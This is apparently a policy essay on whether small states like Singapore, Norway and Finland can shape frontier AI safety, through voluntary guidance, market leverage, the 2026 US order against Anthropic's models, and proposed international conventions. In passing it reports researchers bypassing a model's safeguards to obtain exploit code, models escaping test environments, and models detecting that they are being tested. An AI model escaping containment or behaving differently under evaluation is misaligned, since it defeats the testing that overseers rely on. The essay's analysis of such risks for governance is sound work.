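The last reason is that a weak request can be a step towards a stronger one. In its 1960 resolution, Ireland asked governments only for temporary and voluntary restraint on nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eight years later. Ireland was leading in 1960 even though it asked for so little, so a state can lead without asking for everything the problem needs.

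Ireland, however, had made clear early on that it wanted a binding agreement. For years Singapore did not say what its voluntary guidance should lead to, until its foreign minister proposed an international convention in September 2026. Trajano's suggestion would let Singapore start within ASEAN, whose members could review their voluntary guidelines and work out which countries are ready to enforce rules. Singapore, with its experienced regulators, would be an obvious candidate to go first.

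Teo said in October that AI companies' existing safeguards are insufficient, which makes it harder for Singapore to keep asking for so little. But Teo also pointed out, CNA reported, that malicious users can get round safeguards such as content filters by switching to openly available models. Critics who want binding rules need to address this problem too, because a fine on OpenAI would not stop a criminal who has downloaded another company's model and removed its protections.

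The enforcement objection therefore defeats only the larger claim, that Singapore's voluntary rules make frontier developers safer. The evidence is against that claim, because those developers have treated promises to far more powerful governments as optional. Singapore can still claim to lead on testing methods or on guidance for companies that use AI, where customers and supervisors give firms a reason to follow it.

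### What would show that a voluntary approach works

A government that believes in voluntary rules could design them so that outsiders can check the results. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, aimed at the companies they suit, with a public report after about six months on what each company has done. Singapore could ask every frontier developer with an office there to promise to notify the government within three days if one of the developer's AI agents breaks into a Singaporean system. It could then publish the names of those that agreed and report each year on whether they had kept the promise. If most of the large developers refused, ministers would know that their scheme had the same problem as the Canadian code.

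Signatures alone would prove little, since a company may promise only what it already planned to do. Suppose instead that a developer delayed a release because of a bad result in a voluntary test, while a rival released a similar model. One such case, with documents showing why the developer waited, would be much stronger evidence than many endorsements of a testing toolkit. If the test was Singapore's, the case would also meet the criterion of an effect on frontier developers.

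Singapore will soon have a rough test of whether voluntary guidance changes how companies use AI. From October 2027, banks will have to answer to their supervisor for how they manage AI risks, while retailers and delivery firms that use similar agents will have only IMDA's voluntary framework. IMDA could survey both groups on a simple practice, such as whether a person must approve any large payment that an agent cannot reverse. If the practice spreads about as fast among retailers as among banks, the guidance is changing what companies do. If it spreads only among banks, the supervisor's power was probably the cause, and ministers would have a strong reason to legislate for everyone else. The first survey would have to come before October 2027, because banks are probably already more careful than retailers.

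## Influence over AI companies based elsewhere

Singapore can make its banks manage the risks of AI because it licenses them, but neither it nor any other small state licenses OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that trains frontier models. A country without frontier developers can therefore lead on AI safety only if its government can change what companies outside its jurisdiction do.

### Leicht's case against trying

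Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that rules made outside the United States and China will not constrain frontier developers, and that most safety advocates elsewhere should stop working on such rules. He is writing about middle powers, and his main example is the EU, a market of some 450 million people. If he is right about the EU, a country of six million has even less chance of constraining these developers.

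Leicht thinks the AI Act reflects what people believed about AI in 2023, and that the Commission moves too slowly to keep it current. He makes a partial exception for the safety chapter of the code of practice, which he calls a very effective tool. But he doubts the Commission would enforce even that chapter once it became a real burden on developers, because a developer could ask the US administration for help and European governments fear American retaliation.

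Leicht also thinks the best time for such rules has passed. Foreign regulation works best while few politicians are paying attention, because mid-level officials can then settle the details and companies get used to complying. He suggests this is how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded. AI is now a matter of national strategy, and the US government watches closely who regulates its companies. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," he writes. He expects even less from the UN, which has no real authority over an issue if a major power objects.

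He thinks trying to influence these companies may even do harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss the rules as European imports, and advocates in smaller countries lose credibility at home when they ask their governments to use their limited leverage on a global cause.

Leicht thinks these countries should work on deployment, meaning how people and organisations use AI. Criminals with AI tools are likely to target rich populations whose governments have not prepared, so he recommends investing in defences. He also wants governments to plan for losing jobs to American AI companies that they cannot easily tax. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that middle powers can "compete and even lead" in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

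Singapore would do well by that standard because it has guidelines for banks and a programme for testing applications, but that success would not make frontier models any safer.

### Replies to Leicht

Leicht wrote before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026. The Commission is now reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Commission makes either company change how it contains its models, Leicht's main prediction will have failed. There are reasons to doubt that it will. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* points out that the EU has designated few of the bodies meant to assess AI systems under the Act, and predicts that assessors will fall back on methods developed mainly in the United States.

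South Korea is another possible counterexample. It hosts no frontier developer, yet Schwab and colleagues found that it had passed binding duties for providers of general-purpose models on its own initiative, with a threshold based on computing power. This shows that a country without a frontier developer can legislate, but does not yet show that an American company has changed a model because of the law. Korea also makes memory chips that frontier developers need, an advantage that few small states have.

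Schwab and colleagues accept much of Leicht's argument, including that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories. But they think these countries can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. Their findings suggest this might include comparing incident reports from several developers to see whether the same failure keeps appearing, which no institution has the job of doing. In the laws and guidance they examined, every duty to report an incident requires one organisation to report on what it controls.

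A small state could set up an office to hold AI companies' incident records. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, and an office with all three companies' records might have found a common cause. The companies would not have to change their models to take part, but they would have to trust the host with embarrassing information. According to a Chatham House study summarised by Schwab and colleagues, serious international coordination can be expected only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments have existing institutions to build on. This is a good reason to set up the office early, but also to expect little from it until a crisis comes.

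*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives small states a larger role. Because outsiders cannot see how an AI system works, governments have to rely on audits and certificates, which gives authority to whoever controls the auditing. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's promises, a technically capable third country might do it for them. But an auditor needs access to the models, which a developer or its government can refuse. The two powers may also prefer to rely on their own intelligence agencies, or to make no promises that need checking.

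### The Brussels Effect

The Brussels Effect is the best-known theory of how one jurisdiction regulates companies elsewhere. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* credits it to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who developed it to explain why businesses often follow EU rules outside the EU. In the *de facto* version, a company adopts the EU standard worldwide because running two standards would cost more. In the *de jure* version, other governments copy the EU's law.

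Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) studied the AI Act while it was still a proposal and tentatively concluded that both a *de facto* and a *de jure* Brussels effect were likely for parts of it. They thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely for large American companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk.

Governments have not copied the EU's AI Act as widely as its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. *Issues in Science and Technology* also lists South Korea among the countries that have followed the EU in adopting a single overarching law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks less like the Brussels Effect than like experimentalist governance, in which regulators try out rules, compare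 results and revise them. That would suit small states better, since a useful experiment does not require a large market.

The *de facto* version matters more for frontier safety, and the dispute over it is about what a company must change to comply. To obey the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and keeping a weaker system for other countries then made no economic sense. Joel Christoph argues, in an article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, that AI is different because the trained model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork varies. A company can give its European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

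According to a summary of Iradukunda's argument, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon would have to pay for a second version without that training to sell outside the EU, so it is likely to offer only the safer model everywhere.

The two disagree less than they seem to about frontier models. Christoph treats these as an exception, accepting that the EU's requirements might eventually force changes to the model if the EU specifies them early enough. Leicht also thinks it infeasible to develop wholly separate products for each market. The remaining dispute is whether the EU will demand anything that changes a model and then enforce it.

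### Why market size matters

If a government requires a new safeguard and shuts out developers that refuse, each developer can add the safeguard to its model everywhere, build a separate version for that country, or leave. It will choose whichever costs least. Leaving costs it the profit it would have made there.

| Market | Cost of leaving | Cost of changing the model everywhere | Cost of a separate version | Cheapest choice |
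|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $2,000 million | $100 million | $150 million | Change the model everywhere |
| Large, with a cheap separate version | $2,000 million | $100 million | $30 million | Build a separate version |
| Small | $20 million | $100 million | $150 million | Leave |
| Small, with a cheap separate version | $20 million | $100 million | $30 million | Leave |

The safeguard reaches people in other countries only in the top row. If a separate version becomes cheap, as Christoph expects for most AI rules, the large market loses its influence abroad but still gets the safeguard for its own residents. The small market gets neither benefit, whether or not a separate version is cheap, and its residents lose the product.

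The same calculation can account for Leicht's doubts about enforcement. If the developer thinks there is only a one in fifty chance that the large market will shut it out, the expected cost of refusing to comply falls to $40 million, which is less than the cost of changing the model. The threat works only if the developer puts the chance above one in twenty.

A small state is more likely to succeed if its request costs the developer little. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team at a frontier laboratory preparing its first safety report under the EU's code, which it can write for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also use. If Singapore asked for a copy that cost $500,000 to supply, the developer would comply to keep $20 million of profit from that market. Singapore would learn more about models its banks and hospitals rely on, but it would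 be benefiting from the EU's leverage. If six small markets made the same demand together, $120 million would be at stake, enough to justify changing the model everywhere if a separate version were expensive. However, each state would be tempted to leave the group to keep access to the product.

### The American order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the United States showed how much more power a government has over a developer based in its own country. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards for general use. It had also given a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement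 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

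The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, which shows that a foreign government with skilled testers can get early access. But the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies, so it covered British testers too.

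Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order was prompted by Amazon researchers finding a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and thought the order disproportionate, but it worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

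American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of them, numbering more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

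Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable new models, but it had already worked with them on testing for nearly two years, so not all of this cooperation resulted from the order.

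The new classifier is the clearest effect, since a government's intervention changed a frontier model's safeguards within three weeks. It also supports part of Iradukunda's argument, because Anthropic applied the same safeguard to users everywhere, including in countries that had not requested it. This support is limited, since a classifier is separate from the model and a company could in principle use different classifiers in different countries.

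Washington achieved this with export controls rather than an AI safety law. According to Just Security, only California and New York have passed enforceable duties for frontier developers in the United States, and neither state's law lets regulators halt a release. A government with jurisdiction over a company can therefore have far more influence than a small state with strict safety laws, even if its own are weak.

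### Singapore's answer

The MP Kenneth Tiong asked Singapore's government whether the country needed continued access to frontier AI, how it would secure that access against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept being. In a written answer on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that frontier models were helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses were a small part of demand. It added that capable models were already available for most other uses.

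The ministry expected export controls, geopolitics and commercial considerations to shape access to models for the foreseeable future. "We should therefore be realistic," it wrote, and make the most of the models that remained accessible. It would work with several providers and keep advocating an open AI ecosystem in international forums. It did not say how long a lag would be acceptable.

This answer was candid and mostly sensible. A school or a tax office can probably manage with last year's model. But a lag could do the most harm in cybersecurity, one of the two uses the ministry named. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that no fixed level of ability is good enough there, because what a defender needs depends on what the attacker has. A Singaporean power company with an older model would be at a disadvantage if criminals had found a way to use the newest one.

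Having several providers helps if one company fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if they are all American and the American government restricts them. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at that government's request. Chinese models and open-weight models that Singapore has already downloaded would offer better protection, though they may be less capable, and relying on China would bring its own risks.

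The answer also bears on Singapore's claim to leadership, because the ministry mentioned no concession it could ask of Washington and no formal role in decisions about access. Some European lawmakers, by contrast, publicly called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". There is no clear evidence that their complaints restored access sooner, so Singapore may have lost nothing by staying calm. But a country that must accept whatever access another government allows can hardly claim to influence how that government treats frontier developers.

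### What data centres and chips have bought

Leicht thinks small and middle-sized countries should offer American developers sites, electricity and political support for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. He expects the US government to keep such a bargain, because breaking it would mean giving up computing power American companies had already paid for.

Singapore has more than 70 data centres, which have brought investment and jobs but did not exempt it from the June order. Hosting alone therefore gives little protection, though this does not refute Leicht's proposal, which depends on an explicit guarantee. Singapore is also short of land and energy, so it has less bargaining power than a larger country. If it required safety tests in exchange for a site, a developer could build elsewhere.

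The UAE has used its position more successfully. The Biden administration had drawn up a system that sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on how many advanced chips each could buy. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht says a chip deal with the UAE was the Trump administration's immediate reason for scrapping the system. The UAE had money to buy chips and energy to run them, and it used both as leverage in negotiations. Leicht called this the only serious piece of AI geopolitics by a middle power up to then.

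A small state thus helped change a great power's policy, although the United States also wanted the sales. But the UAE used its leverage to obtain more chips, not to ask American developers to test their models more carefully. About a year later, the order against Fable and Mythos applied to its citizens as it did to other foreigners.

Countries that make essential parts of the chip supply chain have more bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, while Taiwan makes the chips and South Korea makes the memory. Leicht accepts that withholding these goods would give a country real leverage, but calls it economically suicidal. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that middle powers should threaten to side with China if the United States denies them access. That might work for a country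 whose chips America needs, but Singapore would give up its neutrality to make a threat that Washington could probably withstand.

The United States has since tightened its own control over chips abroad. Its chip-licensing rule of 19 November 2026 covers advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia's chips without importing them, through overseas data centres.

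Data centres in third countries were therefore useful to Chinese developers. But Washington, not the host country, decides whether those centres may use American chips to serve Chinese customers. This makes it harder for any data-centre hub to do business equally with the United States and China.

### Money and skilled people

A state that invests in an AI company can ask it questions that a small regulator cannot. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in most large listed companies, and the UAE's MGX has a stake in OpenAI. Either could press for better safety testing, and both have a financial interest in avoiding a disaster. But they also profit if the company grows quickly, so they have a reason not to press too hard.

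A minority shareholder could complain about a release but could not stop it with its votes alone. A fund would have more influence before it invests, when the developer needs capital and the fund can still make safety testing a condition of the deal.

Singapore's workforce has attracted both American and Chinese companies. According to Atlas Institute (2025), Google, Meta, Salesforce, Alibaba and Huawei all run research centres there. The centres bring investment and expertise, and they make it easier to organise meetings of safety researchers, since many of the researchers' employers already have staff there. But they do not give Singapore's government a say in decisions that executives make in California or Hangzhou. The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so even a Singaporean engineer at the company would have had no right to use its newest models.

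Governments also buy AI models, and could refuse to buy untested ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers bind themselves to joint purchasing, which would give them some of the bargaining power of a larger market. A single small government's contracts would be worth too little to make a developer retrain a model, though they might persuade it to hand over a test report.

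### Trusted by both sides, or unwilling to press either

Singapore and Switzerland advertise their neutrality more than any other asset. *Middle powers in AI governance*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that such countries could offer neutral ground where the United States and China negotiate about AI. This is plausible, and Singapore has already persuaded American and Chinese companies to comment on the same research agenda. But the companies would need to trust Singapore much more before letting it inspect a model or hold confidential incident reports.

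A government that hosts benefits from being agreeable, but an inspector sometimes has to announce that a powerful guest has broken a promise. If Singapore stayed neutral by avoiding such announcements to keep everyone coming, it would be useless as an inspector. But a small state that criticised American and Chinese companies at every opportunity might look independent and lose the access it needs to criticise them knowledgeably.

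Singapore's calm answer about the June order could reflect either a hope of mediating later, which would be a reason to avoid a public quarrel over restrictions that have just ended, or simply a fear of offending Washington. The government may also have raised the matter privately. Issues in Science and Technology describes Singapore as walking a tightrope between two powers whose technology sectors are closing themselves off from each other, which will make silence more tempting.

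It would be easier to tell whether developers trust Singapore as a neutral tester if it found serious faults in both an American and a Chinese model. If they did, Singapore could publish both results and expect both developers to return, even if they complained. Its joint testing reports have so far not identified which model produced which result, so developers have had little reason to complain.

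## Proposals by small states for binding international rules

A government whose market is too small to influence a developer can ask other governments to join its demands. In September 2026, Norway and Finland collected signatures for tighter control of frontier models, and Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN treaty. That month, 128 of the 194 delegations in the General Assembly's yearly debate spoke about AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

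### What Norway and Finland asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on one page. In it the leaders make separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
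- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

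The Call does not contain the word "binding", a deadline, a penalty or a figure for any threshold, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, wrote that it demands binding international oversight by governments. Its strongest word, "mandatory", appears in the request to companies, and a company can make a test mandatory only for its own staff. A government would have to pass a law to make the test mandatory for a competitor, and none of the signatories promised to do that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described a "possible" oversight body, which is closer to the text.

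Readers in Norway got another stronger version. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an article for the broadcaster NRK, includes a news agency summary that describes an institution that would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, the institution would call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold, and no state is accused. In his office's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb urged UN members to act so that such bodies would exist. This went further than the Call he had signed, under which members would only explore the idea.

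Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Ten of the countries have fewer than 10 million people, including Norway, Finland, Estonia and Singapore. The UAE also signed, as did larger countries including Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa. Switzerland and Rwanda were not on the launch list. The next day, Stanciuc and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reported 21 countries, so either one more had joined or journalists were counting differently. The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

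Neither the United States nor China signed the Call, and The Hague Insider questioned whether global rules could work without them. Among the signatories, only the Commission can already inspect frontier models and fine their developers, but it gained those powers seven weeks before the Call.

An NRK interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. Micaelsen conceded that the question was fair but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. His answer is a candid description of a small state's position, but it doesn't explain why the appeal should work.

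Norway has at least continued its work on AI safety. In October its government was preparing a new AI safety strategy (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). On 12 November Micaelsen signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, are to share methods for testing models, and the two governments will look for ways their international initiatives can support each other. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it could give Norway some of the expertise it would need to argue about thresholds.

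### Singapore's idea of a convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that governments should consider every option, and named a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" as one of them. In his view, they might also need an institution to set common technical standards. Headlines in The Straits Times and CNA (*Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026) presented this call to explore options as a proposal.

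Singapore made a proposal only in a loose sense. A government that wants the UN to negotiate a treaty normally drafts a resolution, finds co-sponsors and asks the General Assembly to open talks. African states did this for a framework convention on tax. The Assembly agreed to negotiate in December 2024 over American objections, and the United States walked out of the talks two months later. As of early December 2026, Singapore does not appear to have published a draft or named any co-sponsors.

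Balakrishnan was just as tentative elsewhere. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he asked at the Asia Society in New York, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?", and mentioned the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change. CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) reports that on 15 October he called for a compact between governments, technology firms and the wider international community. A compact that includes companies could be a step towards a treaty or a softer substitute for one.

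A state has good reasons to raise an idea before drafting anything. A text that the United States rejected at once might end the discussion, and other countries are more likely to support a treaty they helped to write. But a minister who has only asked a question can drop it without embarrassment. Singapore was not alone. Garekar notes that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used his own UN speech to call for a common international legal framework.

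Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt", because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make. He still wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Ruling out a halt makes a convention easier for Washington and Beijing to consider, but it also concedes, before talks begin, the demand that would have restrained developers most.

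### How a framework convention works

A framework convention lets governments agree on the easy parts first. They settle on a goal, create a regular conference and a secretariat, and usually promise to report on what they are doing. More detailed duties come in later treaties called protocols, which each member can accept or refuse.

In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and to report their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added binding limits for industrial countries five years later. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. The main text of the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention is more detailed. For example, members must make health warnings cover at least 30 per cent of the main faces of a cigarette packet within three years of joining. A later protocol deals with smuggling.

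| Step | Climate | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to negotiate | December 1990 | May 1999 |
| They adopt the convention | May 1992 | May 2003 |
| The convention enters into force | March 1994 | February 2005 |
| They adopt the first protocol | December 1997 | November 2012 |
| The protocol enters into force | February 2005 | September 2018 |

Climate negotiators finished their convention in seventeen months because they postponed the hardest question, binding limits on emissions. The first such limits took almost thirteen more years to enter into force. An AI convention could avoid some of this delay by following the tobacco convention and putting one or two precise duties, such as incident reporting, in its main text.

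The tobacco convention works without the United States, which signed but never ratified it, because each member regulates the cigarettes on sale in its own territory. Governments could write a similar treaty about how companies sell and use AI. It would offer less protection from the dangers of frontier models, because an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a Norwegian hospital's computers even if nobody in Norway has bought the model. A treaty on those dangers, like one on carbon dioxide emissions, has to include the countries where they originate.

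Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer. They adopted a framework convention in 1985 and, in 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States, home to the largest producer, DuPont, wanted the protocol. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a producer risked losing customers if its government refused to join.

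### What an AI convention would need

Negotiators would first have to decide which models the treaty covers. The computation used in training is easy to measure, but a developer can make a model more dangerous without exceeding a computation limit. The capability thresholds in the Norwegian and Finnish text are more closely tied to the danger, but they depend on tests that governments trust. The joint exercises that Singapore helped to lead show that automated judges are still unreliable when evaluating agents, and some models can detect that they are being tested. The treaty could state the principle and leave the specific thresholds to an annex that members revise by vote. Members of the Montreal Protocol can already tighten its limits by vote, without every parliament having to ratify the change.

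Someone would also have to check compliance. Balakrishnan offered two models, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and neither fits well. Countries follow the ITU's rules on radio frequencies largely because breaking them would interfere with their own signals. A developer that skips a safety test suffers no such penalty and may gain a few weeks on its rivals. Balakrishnan's comparison with traffic lights has the same weakness, because drivers who run a red light usually endanger themselves as well as others.

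The IAEA inspects mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency that followed this model would inspect Norway and Singapore thoroughly, but it would see only what the United States and China allowed it to see in their own countries.

Consent is therefore the hardest condition. Suppose the United States has joined a convention that sets a threshold for hacking ability, and an American developer's model exceeds it during testing in March. The developer tells the US government, which notifies the new institution. The institution's experts repeat the test, and the members meet to agree on safeguards before the model's release in April. If the United States had not joined, nobody would have to notify the institution, and its experts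 might not see the model until its release. The members could still keep the model off their markets until it passed a test, and that threat might be large enough to matter if the EU took part.

A clause on when the treaty takes effect could reassure states that fear acting alone, since the treaty would bind nobody until enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 countries, including industrial ones responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, Russia's ratification was enough to meet the emissions threshold. The main AI developers are in the United States and China, and no third country could make up for a US refusal as Russia did. If the clause counted frontier developers or their computing power, the United States could probably block the treaty by itself, and if it counted only countries, the treaty could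 take effect without the United States or China.

### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, took a different approach by inviting companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as France, Canada, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Finland and Norway. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Singapore, Estonia, Switzerland and the UAE were not among the first signatories either.

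The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They thought the Network could help make test results easier to compare, which would suit Singapore's institute even though Singapore had not signed. According to Stanciuc, they also promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The Dutch government lists the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) as a diplomatic statement, so it is not a treaty.

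The signatories' promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" may be more useful than it looks. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it may mean no more than obeying American and European law. But a Norwegian authority could formally recognise a testing standard and ask both companies whether they meet it. They could answer the question, or reply that Norway is not the competent authority for a model trained in California. Other governments would learn from either response how far the companies think their promise extends.

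The Paris Call includes fewer countries than the Norwegian and Finnish text but commits some of the companies that matter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres added the missing deadline on 23 November. Al Jazeera reported that he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. However, a secretary-general cannot open treaty negotiations, and only governments can agree to be bound.

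Two days later, a UN vote showed how hard agreement will be. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the EU, Norway and Switzerland opposed it.

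Norway and Finland opposed the draft, although they had asked UN members in September to build on existing international mechanisms. Ireland, speaking for the EU's members, objected on procedural grounds, saying the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also opposed it and described their objections as mainly procedural. A state could therefore reject this draft and still want a stronger treaty. However, UN members could not agree even on a non-binding text that did not deal with frontier safety.

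The vote is also somewhat encouraging for Singapore, because seventy-nine votes were enough to win and the forum of small states that Singapore chairs has more members than that. The members do not vote as a bloc, but Singapore could plausibly find a majority for opening negotiations if it was willing to offend Washington. A majority could not make the United States join, as the tax talks show.

### Voluntary at home, mandatory abroad

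Singapore signed a text that calls for mandatory testing before release, yet requires no such testing at home. Critics can reasonably ask why other governments should accept a duty that Singapore has not imposed on anyone. This criticism does not apply equally to all the small states that signed.

| State | September Call | Paris Call, 9 November | Binding rules for frontier developers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
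| Finland | Launched it | Signed | Yes, through the EU |
| Norway | Launched it | Signed | Planned, by adopting the EU's law |
| Estonia | Signed | Not among first signatories | Yes, through the EU |
| Singapore | Signed | Not among first signatories | No |
| UAE | Signed | Not among first signatories | No general duty |
| Switzerland | Not among first signatories | Not among first signatories | No |

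Finland and Estonia are asking other states to accept rules close to those they already accept themselves. Norway is moving toward accepting similar rules, although it has not had to choose between its own rules and its access to the European market. Singapore and the UAE are the most open to the charge of asking others to accept rules that they do not accept themselves. Switzerland is less open to that charge because it has asked for less.

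Singapore's best reply is that a small state needs common rules because acting alone would drive business away without making anyone safer. If many countries required the same test, a developer that objected would have nowhere better to go. Singapore can therefore consistently ask for a common rule while declining to go first. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from cross-border risks unless they cooperate. Companies might gain as well. *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a Norwegian government speech mostly about online fraud, accepts that differing national requirements are a real burden for global platforms.

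This reply has some merit, but it has become weaker since the EU began to enforce its rules. Developers that sell their most capable models in Europe must already evaluate them, so Singapore could require a copy of the evidence from those evaluations without driving developers away. The reply also fails for incident reporting, which Singapore could require now with little burden on developers.

Tan Kiat How offered a different defence on 24 September, three days after the Call appeared. Lee reports him saying that countries should agree on how to evaluate models, when a dangerous ability calls for extra safeguards, and how to report incidents, but did not all need to regulate AI alike. Singapore and Norway could then share a test that was compulsory only in Norway. But the Call says testing should be mandatory. If each government can decide whether to enforce it, a developer's customers will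 be safest under the strictest governments, and the model will still be available everywhere else.

Singapore could answer the charge without regulating before other countries do. Parliament could pass a law that requires testing before release and takes effect once, say, ten other signatories of the Call have similar laws. Developers would face no new duty until then, and investors would have no immediate reason to leave. Other governments would know what Singapore was waiting for, and Singapore's ministers would find it harder to change the condition later.

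### Cost and effect so far

Signing the Call required very little of these governments. Even an insincere leader could easily have signed, since the text names no company or great power and doesn't commit signatories to a law or a budget. Supporting a framework convention can also require little, because a government can join the convention, attend its conferences and then refuse the protocol that contains the real duties. Norway and Finland did more than the others by drafting the text and finding signatories, but the sacrifice was small compared with Norway's work on cluster munitions, when it destroyed its own stockpile.

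Small states could take more demanding steps that, unlike speeches, would expose their governments to losses. Norway's government could ask its wealth fund to expect independent testing from the AI companies it partly owns, and to vote against directors who refuse. Singapore could put a draft resolution to the General Assembly even though the United States might vote against it.

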